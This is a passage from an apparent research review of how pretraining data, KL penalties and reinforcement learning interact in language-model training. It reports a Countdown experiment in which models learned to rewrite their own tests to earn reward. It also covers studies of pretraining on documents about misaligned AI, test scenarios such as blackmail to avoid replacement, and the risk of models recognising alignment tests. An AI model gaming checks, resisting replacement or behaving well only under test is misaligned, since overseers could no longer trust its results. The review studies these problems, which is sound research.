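In theory, repeated resets only weaken the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, before rescaling. After $i$ rounds the factor is $e^{ir/\beta}$, the same as after one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets could do more. On summarising Reddit posts, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no weaker fixed penalty matched this. Resets made almost no difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.5% without them and 82.0% with them), and the results on AlpacaFarm were mixed.

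The NVIDIA team also used the penalty to keep the model's word choices varied. Under plain GRPO, the entropy of those choices fell sharply early in training. A small KL penalty slowed the fall. So did DAPO's looser upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely words gain probability faster, and a bonus that switches on when entropy gets too low. This is good evidence that the three methods can partly substitute for one another in keeping entropy up, though not necessarily in their effect on accuracy.

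The team argues that dropping the penalty suits base models, but that keeping it helps a model that already reasons well. But the long *JustRL* run, which also started from a distilled model of this size, succeeded without the penalty or resets, at least in mathematics.

### Cheating despite the penalty

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) tested the KL penalty on a version of the number game Countdown that allowed cheating. The model had to write its solution in one file and return a second file of tests unchanged. The reward came from running the solution against the returned tests, so the model could earn it by rewriting them. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on examples, 10% of which cheated in this way, and then ran reinforcement learning with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The cheating rate ended above 96% with all three weights.

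These weights were too small to prevent it. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats 10% of the time, matching its training examples, and never solves a particular problem honestly. Switching to cheating every time raises its average reward on that problem from 0.1 to 1. The KL divergence of the switch is $\log 10$, or 2.3, so even with the larger weight the penalty is only 0.023 points. Holding cheating to half of the answers would take a weight of about 0.46, according to the formula for the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty. Damani and colleagues did not try penalties this strong. Such penalties would also have slowed honest learning, because they discourage any change to the model, good or bad.

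Their own method, VARL, trains a second model to distinguish the example answers from the language model's answers. The reward for passing the tests is multiplied by the estimated probability that the answer came from the examples. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, apparently because frequent cheating made the language model's answers easy to recognise. By the end, the cheating rate was 1%, and the share of problems that the model really solved had risen from 20% to about 60%. VARL also included a KL penalty of 0.001, so the improvement came from the change to the reward. VARL depends on most of the examples being honest and might fail otherwise.

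The penalty was ineffective here rather than redundant, since the model would not have cheated if another part of the original training had been serving the same purpose. On-policy training could not help either, because the model already tended to cheat, so cheating was close to its starting point. Damani and colleagues similarly explain that the penalty failed because a cheating answer can share most of its words with an honest one, which makes a penalty computed word by word nearly the same for both.

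### A run with every restraint removed

A four-score test of the penalty would train a model with and without a correctly coded penalty, first in an ordinary recipe and then in an unrestrained one with no clipping, a high learning rate, a long run, and answers from an old copy of the model. If the penalty helped much more in the unrestrained recipe, it would be redundant in the ordinary one. If it helped in neither, it would be dispensable for that task or too weak to matter. The scores should cover abilities the model had before this training and, where the reward is exploitable, include an independent measure of quality. The unrestrained runs might collapse with or without the penalty, which would leave nothing to compare.

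None of the studies above removes all of these restraints together. Chen and colleagues come closest.

| | Han and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight removed | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Clipping | 20% limit | None |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 to 0.0001 |
| Length of training | 500 steps | Two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 prompts |
| Answers from the current model | Yes | Yes |
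| What the tests measured | Mathematics | The trained task and other abilities |

Chen and colleagues' models usually kept their other abilities without the KL penalty or clipping, so clipping cannot explain why those abilities survived. Training on fresh answers from the current model probably does, although the short training may also explain it. A longer run with answers from increasingly old copies of the model would help separate these two explanations.

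## How much of what post-training teaches is already in the pretraining data?

Random rewards improved some base models but not others, and one likely reason is that their pretraining data differed. If that data contains helpful answers, refusals and worked reasoning, a base model can learn from them before post-training begins.

### Assistant-like text on the web

Much of this text predates chatbots. Forums, advice columns and how-to sites are full of people answering questions, and most of the LIMA examples came from such sites.

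Developers also favour web pages that resemble this material. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to score the quality of candidate web pages for Olmo 3. Their examples of good text were an instruction dataset, answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and two collections of chatbot conversations, including one of real ChatGPT use. Their examples of poor text came from a general sample of the web. Within each topic, they favoured high-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A page that reads like a chatbot's answer should therefore be more likely to enter the training data, even if a person wrote it.

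Chatbots have also written some of the text on the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Olmo 3's midtraining data includes pages collected as late as June 2025. For *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining sources for paragraphs that begin with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", and collected 1,800 documents. People also write the first two phrases, but the third is typical of chatbots. The count doesn't show how common chatbot text is, because the researchers were looking for such documents.

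### Instructions and reasoning added on purpose

Developers now also put assistant data into the last part of a base model's training. Ettinger and colleagues did this in Olmo 3's midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens, to prepare the model for post-training.

| Type of data | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
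| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1% |

The instruction data used to train Olmo 3's base models includes about 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3's SFT dataset, compared with LIMA's thousand examples. Much of the reasoning data comes from models that had been trained with reinforcement learning, such as QwQ and OpenAI's o4-mini. Some of it was designed to demonstrate habits such as backtracking, which Gandhi and colleagues had linked to larger gains from reinforcement learning. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already learned some of what other developers taught their models in post-training.

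Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7, with the largest gain in mathematics (43.1 to 48.7). These tests measured knowledge and skills, so they don't show how much more like an assistant the model became. The team also fine-tuned the models trained on each candidate mix and tested them again. The average score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rose from 35.2 with the first of five mixes to 37.3 with the last. The team therefore chose the base model's data partly for how well the model would respond to post-training.

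Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a similar approach for a model with 3 billion parameters. The developers added instruction and reasoning datasets in the last 1.1 trillion of about 11 trillion pretraining tokens. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this final mix from its published proportions and found that written-out reasoning made up only 0.55% of it. Over the whole stage, that would still be about 6 billion tokens, compared with 8.3 billion in Olmo 3's midtraining.

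### Two opening tokens

Wang and colleagues tested how much reasoning base models had already learned from such data. They found that the first tokens of an answer strongly predicted whether Olmo-3-7B, the smaller Olmo 3 base model, would solve a problem. Their prompt ended without a full stop, so the model usually began by adding one. If it then left a blank line, it almost always wrote "Okay" next and began to reason. If it added only a single line break, it often wrote "Answer" and immediately gave a result, which was right only 14% of the time.

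The probability that a model gives a particular answer to a prompt $x$ has two factors:

$$p(c,y\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Here $c$ is the opening and $y$ is the rest of the answer. A model may score badly because it continues poorly or because it rarely writes an opening that it would continue well. The researchers separated these causes by supplying the opening and leaving the model's weights unchanged.

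They chose the opening without using any correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write and, for each one, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems. They then picked the opening whose answers agreed most, as measured by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a)$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of the 16 answers that give the result $a$. If all 16 agree, $H$ is zero, and if they split evenly between two results, it is 1 bit. The best opening for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop and blank line, which form a single token, followed by "Okay". It lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44.

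The researchers compared the base model given this cue with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which the Olmo team trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. They also gave the cue to the RL-Zero model. Testing for redundancy requires all four scores, from each model with and without the cue.

| Test | Base | Base with cue | RL-Zero | RL-Zero with cue | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
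| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 | −35.4 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 64.0 | −37.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 | −25.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 34.4 | −12.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 67.6 | −20.5 |

On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised the score by 32.8 points without the two-token cue but lowered it by 2.6 points with the cue. Reinforcement learning and the cue are therefore redundant on this test. A ceiling on scores cannot explain the result, because Olmo-3-7B-Think, which has the same base model and full post-training, scored 96.5%. That score also shows that the cue cannot replace full post-training.

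The cue was a weaker substitute for reinforcement learning on harder problems. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning added 23.2 points without the cue and 11.1 with it, so about half of its effect remained. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero model did much worse than the base model with the cue, for unclear reasons.

The cue seems to help the model use an ability it already has. The base model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue, and 95.4% with it. Longer answers do not explain the gain. The cue lengthened the average answer from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but replacing "Okay" with random tokens produced even longer answers, and only 33% to 47% of those were right.

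### What reinforcement learning changed

Wang and colleagues also had one model begin an answer and the other finish it. The first model wrote everything up to the first blank line, plus the two tokens after it.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-Zero | 43.7% |
| RL-Zero | RL-Zero | 75.1% |
| RL-Zero | Base model | 77.7% |

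Changing the opening changed accuracy by more than 30 points, while changing which model wrote the rest changed it by less than 3. In the researchers' own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the cue from 14% to 65%. They reached similar accuracy without reinforcement learning by editing one matrix in the base model's last layer to make the cue more likely.

Whether a model uses a learned opening can also depend on the prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.7% with its training prompt but only 54.3% with a different one. Supplying the opening cue raised the second score to 92.4%. An ablation that tests a model with an unfamiliar prompt could therefore make reinforcement learning look much less effective than it was.

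Cues also worked for some other models. The opening "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500, close to the 86.8% scored by its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the main model in the random-rewards experiments, gained only 2 to 3 points from its best openings because it already wrote full solutions. No tested opening raised Llama 3.1 8B above 2% with the same prompt, which fits the earlier finding that random rewards barely helped Llama.

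### Turning "chicken" into a cue

"Okay" opens 82.5% of the reasoning examples in Olmo 3's midtraining data. To test whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the midtraining three times, each time using 10 billion tokens, the same starting checkpoint and the same order of documents. The first run used the original data. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The third made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents.

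| Opening after the blank line | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also replaces "Question:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

These MATH-500 scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because the runs were shorter. After midtraining on the original data, a model given "Chicken" as its first word responded to an algebra problem by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. After midtraining on the data with the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used the word for the bird or the food in ordinary sentences.

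The edits also raised scores when no opening was supplied, and the researchers could not establish why, so small differences between the columns mean little. But "Chicken" gained 34.8 points, far more than this general rise. In a full run with 100 billion tokens, it reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model.

The word "Okay" still improved accuracy after the researchers removed it from the midtraining data, even though the model almost never wrote it on its own. The probability that it would follow the prompt and blank line fell from 15% to about one in two million. The researchers suggest the effect survived because the word had already improved accuracy before midtraining began.

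This is a direct case of redundancy within the training data. Midtraining can produce the effect by itself, since "Chicken" had no useful effect before midtraining and almost the same effect as "Okay" after it. Yet removing "okay" from midtraining did not weaken the "Okay" cue, so a leave-one-out test would suggest that midtraining had nothing to do with the effect.

Pretraining may not be the only reason "Okay" kept its effect. "Hmm" opened just 13 of the 148,607 reasoning examples, yet it worked about as well as "Okay" after midtraining on the original data (30.4% against 31.9%). The model may have learned to treat similar conversational openings alike. If so, the other such openings that remained in the midtraining data could also have preserved the effect of "Okay".

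The experiment also worked with far less reasoning data. The researchers changed "Okay" to "Chicken" at about 1,500 places in 1.7 million documents from SmolLM3's final pretraining mix. After 2 billion tokens of training, accuracy with "Chicken" was 11.7%, compared with 1.1% after training on the original mix. "Okay" again remained effective, with accuracy of 19.0% compared with 19.3%.

Instructions in a prompt can also get their effect from the training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in Olmo 3's midtraining data. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then gave 16.5% accuracy on MATH-500, up from 6.4%, and "Think step by step" gave 14.9%. Prompts such as URIAL may therefore work partly because their wording resembles text that came before good answers in the training data.

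### Refusals before safety training

Base models can also refuse harmful requests, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported in a 2024 post, *Base LLMs refuse too*. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an internal signal that controls refusal in 13 chat models. Wang and colleagues cite the post by Kissane and colleagues as evidence of something similar in base models.

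Wang and colleagues measured refusals in Olmo-3-7B using XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar. They formatted each request as a user's message to an assistant and sampled eight answers to it. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

| Opening of the answer | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
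|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| Full stop, blank line, "Okay" | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Space, "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |

The base model refused 56% of the unsafe requests without any help. An ablation of safety training on this model could therefore make the training look less important than it would for a base model that never refuses.

With the mathematics cue, the model usually considered the request before answering. When asked how to commit a massacre, it called this "a serious and illegal question" and refused. With "Okay," after a space, it was more likely to go straight into instructions. The difference came mainly from the blank line, since adding or removing the comma hardly changed the results. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse almost everything. In seven of eight attempts, it even refused to explain how to kill a Python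 process.

The selective refusals depend on the model. Wang and colleagues found that a blank line and "Okay" lowered two Qwen3 base models' refusal rate for unsafe requests. "I'm sorry" and "Sure" had similar effects on Olmo and Qwen.

Olmo-3-7B had not gone through a safety-training stage, but its data contained refusals, and its midtraining included data made for SFT. The experiment therefore cannot show that a model would learn to refuse from ordinary human writing. Testing that would require a base model whose data contains no chatbot text.

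### A model trained on text from before 1931

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Some of these books answer questions or give instructions, but they predate chatbots by almost a century.

Some later text did get into the data, since the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues explain that such text can come from modern documents with wrong dates, or from recent introductions and footnotes in old books. These sources probably contain little assistant dialogue, but the filter that missed them could also have missed some dialogue.

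Levine and colleagues first trained talkie with SFT on question-and-answer pairs they made from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, because existing instruction datasets would have taught it modern knowledge and manners. They then used a modern model to write new prompts and trained talkie with DPO on its own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They finished with another round of SFT on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

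During the DPO stage, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts held back from training. The starting score of 2.0 includes the effect of SFT on the old manuals. Levine and colleagues give no rating for the base model or the finished one, so the contribution of the other two stages is unknown. The same judge supplied the preferences for training, so part of the rise may come from fitting the model to that particular judge.

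Those tastes are modern, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie came out of this training answering in numbered lists, like a present-day web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie less true to its period, and they hope to use historical models as judges instead. As with URIAL and LIMA, the substitute introduced a modern idea of a good answer, even though the pretraining data contained almost no examples of it.

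A second model could help separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of compute. So far they have used it to compare general abilities. The twin did better on knowledge tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and simple arithmetic.

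If both base models received the same post-training, scoring talkie and the twin before and after it would also test whether modern web text is redundant with post-training. The project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, offers three of these four models; the post-trained twin is missing.

The comparison would have confounds. A modern judge would probably favour the twin's style from the start, so the tests should include tasks that a program can check and that need no modern knowledge. Errors in scanned text also weaken talkie. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. If the twin needed less post-training, the cause could just as easily be human question-and-answer pages as text from chatbots. A third model, trained only on web pages from before late 2022,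 would help distinguish these two causes.

### What "base model" means in different years

ChatGPT did not exist when the InstructGPT team compared its model with GPT-3 in early 2022, so the base model had to learn how to answer questions almost entirely from text that people had written for one another. Hewitt and colleagues' 2024 experiments used OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately added instructions to its pretraining data. A year later, the same institute trained the base model of Olmo 3 on data that included about 6 billion tokens of instructions and 8 billion of reasoning.

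Developers also draw the boundary between base-model training and post-training in different places. Ettinger and colleagues count Olmo 3's midtraining as part of base-model training, while Hugging Face counts SmolLM3's midtraining, on 140 billion tokens of reasoning, as post-training. Removing "all post-training" would therefore remove midtraining from SmolLM3 but not from Olmo 3, although it teaches reasoning in both.

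A small effect from skipping SFT on Olmo 3 is weak evidence about GPT-3, whose main source of example assistant answers was SFT. Starting from a checkpoint saved before midtraining, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem. But some of Olmo 3's earlier data is web pages selected by a classifier trained on ChatGPT conversations as examples of good text.

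## What happens when pretraining and post-training are varied together?

The comparison between talkie and its modern twin still lacks one of its four models, but other teams have tested more combinations of pretraining and post-training. They mostly use small models because each change to the pretraining data requires a new pretraining run, or at least a new final stage like the one in which "Chicken" replaced "Okay".

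The advantage that some pretraining data gives a base model can shrink after post-training in two ways. Post-training may teach the same behaviour to the model trained without the data, which is substitution, or it may undo the data's effect in the model trained with it. The interaction contrast, which is the gain from both ingredients together minus the sum of their separate gains, is negative in both cases, but only substitution is evidence that the ingredients are redundant. If the advantage grows after post-training, the contrast is positive and the ingredients are complementary.

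### Text about how AIs behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model picks up its behaviour as an AI assistant from descriptions of AIs in its pretraining data. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining. One was trained on ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, discarding 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of invented articles, papers and stories about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AI behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

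The main test has 2,671 questions. Each describes a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would serve the AI's own goals. The invented documents cover the same situations. All four models then had the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs, both modelled on Olmo 3's. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The contrast compares each model's percentage of aligned choices with the ordinary model's, so a higher score is better.

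| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 | |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 | −4.2 |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8 | 26.8 | +20.3 |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2 | 12.4 | −6.9 |

The figures after post-training come from tests with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", because the base models' prompts also identified them as AIs. With a prompt that also described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model's rate fell to 33.5%. Comparing that figure with 44.7% would overstate the effect of post-training, because part of the difference comes from the prompt.

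The aligned documents improved the score by 35.5 points before post-training and by 28.6 points after it. Most of their effect therefore survived, and the small loss came mostly from the model with the documents getting slightly worse. The contrast has a standard error of roughly 3 points from differences between prompt wordings alone. Variation between training runs would add to that, but Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the pretraining.

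Post-training did little for the ordinary model on this test, so it didn't substitute for the documents. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training data mostly concern misuse and toxic language, whereas the test concerns deception and power-seeking. Better-targeted safety training might have made the documents redundant. Olmo 3 7B, whose developers created most of that post-training data, chose the misaligned action only 13.6% of the time on the same questions. It also had different pretraining and a round of RLVR, so the comparison suggests that something can replace the documents but doesn't show what.

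The misaligned documents made the base model worse, yet after post-training it did better than the ordinary model by 14.2 points. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. If so, the harmful documents and the post-training that corrects for them would be complements. But part of the change came before post-training. The model's misalignment had already dropped early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents, and the team has no explanation for that.

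In a further experiment, they added the aligned documents to the filtered data. Before post-training, filtering improved the score by 13.8 points without the documents and by 5.0 with them. After post-training, the gains were 9.6 and 1.8. Filtering therefore added 8.8 and 7.8 fewer points when the documents were present, which suggests that it is partly redundant with them. Before post-training, however, this holds only for gains measured in points, because filtering cut the remaining misaligned choices by 31% without the documents and by 54% with them. After post-training, the cuts were 23% and 15%, so the two ingredients overlap on both measures, though a gain of 1.8 points is close to the noise.

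### Similar documents in a larger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers tested the same kind of document on a model about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy had neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety data.

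| Test | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned better | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, one better and one worse | Both the same or better |
| Tasks for agents, on average | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The chat tests included conversations selected from ChatGPT traffic because they tend to elicit deception, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The agent tasks included impossible coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

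The two studies differ in several ways, but timing and amount of data probably don't explain the whole disagreement. Tice and colleagues also trained models that saw only about 500 million tokens of the documents, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table again shows the percentage of misaligned choices, which went from 44.7% to 41.0% for the ordinary model.

| Documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
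|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | During midtraining | 6.0 | 20.2 |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Misaligned | During midtraining | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5 | 47.5 |

Late documents had a larger effect on the base model, but post-training removed more of it. The advantage from aligned documents added after midtraining fell from 43.8 points to 26.6, and the harm from misaligned ones fell from 28.8 to 6.5. The aligned documents still kept about 61% of their effect, even though the model saw them late and in an amount close to OpenAI's. One possibility the researchers raise is that OpenAI's larger model needs more of them.

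The type of post-training may matter more. Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO with safety examples, and their models answered with a single choice. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and its models reasoned before answering or acting. Reasoning could lead a model away from the first answer its pretraining makes likely. Neither team tried both kinds of post-training on the same base model, so this is a guess.

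The best-supported explanation is that the aligned documents help less on tests that resemble them less. In OpenAI's results, the documents still helped on questions about the situations they describe, helped less on questions drawn from a textbook, and gave no consistent benefit on chat and agent tasks. The models ranked in the same order on the questions that both teams used. Tice and colleagues found no such decline on the textbook questions, where the aligned documents still improved results by 29.2 points after post-training. But on personality questionnaires, which resemble the documents less, post-training removed most of the differences between their models. Ordinary stories about good AIs, mostly set in less dangerous situations, also worked less well than documents about the tested situations.

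The lack of a difference on the distant tests may mean that the documents never had an effect there, rather than that post-training removed one. The documents may have taught the model what an AI chooses in a certain kind of story without affecting how it handles a coding task. OpenAI's models may also have had less room to improve, because all three scored much higher on the multiple-choice questions than the smaller models did.

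On several tests, OpenAI's model behaved better after training on the misaligned documents than after training without any documents. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The researchers also warn that such documents might teach a model to recognise alignment tests, in which case a better score would not mean better behaviour.

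### Reasoning data in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a similar experiment on reasoning in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025). They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One had no dedicated reasoning data. For each of the others, a fifth of the tokens came from solved problems, using either a small, carefully selected set with long solutions, a large and varied set of mixed quality, or both. They then fine-tuned all four models on the small set. The table's columns average different benchmarks, so the difference between them is meaningless.

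| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small selected set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. This is convincing for the large set, where doubling the fine-tuning data closed only about a fifth of the 21-point gap between the first and last rows. It is less convincing for the small set of solutions, where fine-tuning partly substituted for pretraining. Doubling closed more than half of the gap, and the model without reasoning data in pretraining caught up in science (40.7 against 40.0) and nearly caught up in mathematics (48.1 against 50.5). Most of the remaining gap was in code, where it scored 14.6 against 24.8.

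Doubling the fine-tuning data is also a modest test, given that the other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. And the team did not double the selected fine-tuning data for a model pretrained on reasoning data, so we can't tell whether the extra examples would have helped such a model less, as we would expect if the two kinds of data were redundant.

Adding the small set to the large one did not change scores right after pretraining but raised them by 4.3 points after SFT. Either the base-model tests missed what the model had learned, or the model needed fine-tuning before it could use it. A team that evaluated only base models would have dropped the small set.

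A poor choice of fine-tuning data can also undo the advantage. The three models with reasoning data averaged 45.0 after SFT on the small selected set but only about 31 after SFT on the large varied set. That is close to the 29.9 scored by the model that had no reasoning data but received the better fine-tuning. Instruction following, however, was higher after the varied set (about 55 against 44).

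The team also put the models in the first and last rows through a round of reinforcement learning, and reports that the gap between models with and without reasoning data widens at every stage. But the averages it compares cover different tests and different fine-tuning sets. The eight benchmarks used after reinforcement learning are among those used after SFT, so weighting each category's post-SFT average by its number of tests gives comparable scores.

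| Reasoning data in pretraining | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Both sets | 56.9 | 56.7 |

The contrast is $56.7-56.9-37.9+36.1=-2.0$. This round of reinforcement learning hardly changed either model, and the gap between them narrowed from about 21 points to about 19, so most of the advantage from pretraining remained.

### What pretraining leaves for reinforcement learning

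It is hard to know how much of a task a base model has already seen in web-scale data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. Their models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then ran GRPO on problems from four ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

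They measured how often a model solves a problem on one attempt and how often it succeeds at least once in 128 attempts. The second measure is a better guide to which problems the model can solve at all.

| Operations in the problem | Base model | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Better first attempts, no gain over 128 attempts |
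| 11 to 14 | Solves some within 128 attempts | Gains over 128 attempts when training uses problems of this difficulty |
| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Gains over 128 attempts after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations |

On problems that pretraining covered, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but did not widen the range of problems it could solve, so in that respect it was redundant with pretraining. On harder problems, reinforcement learning raised success over 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points, but only when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the reward barely rose because the model almost never found a correct solution to learn from.

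The gain from reinforcement learning also disappears when pretraining covers too little. Zhang and colleagues set the same arithmetic in two kinds of story, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included only the simplest problems of the second kind, which was then used in half of the reinforcement learning. When those simple problems made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems of that kind. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are thus complementary when coverage is low and become substitutes as coverage grows.

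The team also divided a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Spending most of it on midtraining gave the best first-attempt results on problems of that difficulty, while spending most of it on reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The two stages could partly replace each other at the difficulty used in training, but each contributed something on harder problems.

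*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows the same ingredients interacting in opposite ways in two models. The task uses two operations on a string of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying both in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu first trained each model on the separate operations until it performed them almost perfectly. Some copies were then given 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. Finally, every copy went through the same reinforcement learning, repeated with three random seeds. Each contrast compares a row with the same model's row for no examples.

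| Model | Combined examples | Before reinforcement learning | After | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | +38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | +23.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.0% | 47.6% | |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | −4.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% | −44.7 |

Qwen3 gained nothing from reinforcement learning without combined examples, so the examples and reinforcement learning were complementary. Gemma gained 47.6 points from reinforcement learning without any combined examples and only 2.9 points after 300 of them, so for Gemma the two look like substitutes. Both models had scored zero on the test before reinforcement learning, but they differed on the training problems. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement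 learning some successes to reward.

Gemma's contrast of −44.7 also reflects a ceiling effect, since 300 examples left few errors to remove. Reinforcement learning removed 48% of Gemma's errors without examples and about 72% of those that remained after 300 examples, so the two are not redundant on a proportional scale. For a developer who needs 96% accuracy, though, the examples make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

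### Safety data in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues put preference information into pretraining before these experiments, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They conditioned pretraining on scores for how well a text matched human preferences, so that the model learned to distinguish text with good scores from text with bad ones. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models with around 100 million parameters. The comparison shows that it matters whether the information goes into pretraining or fine-tuning, but it can't measure how the two interact, because no model had the information in both.

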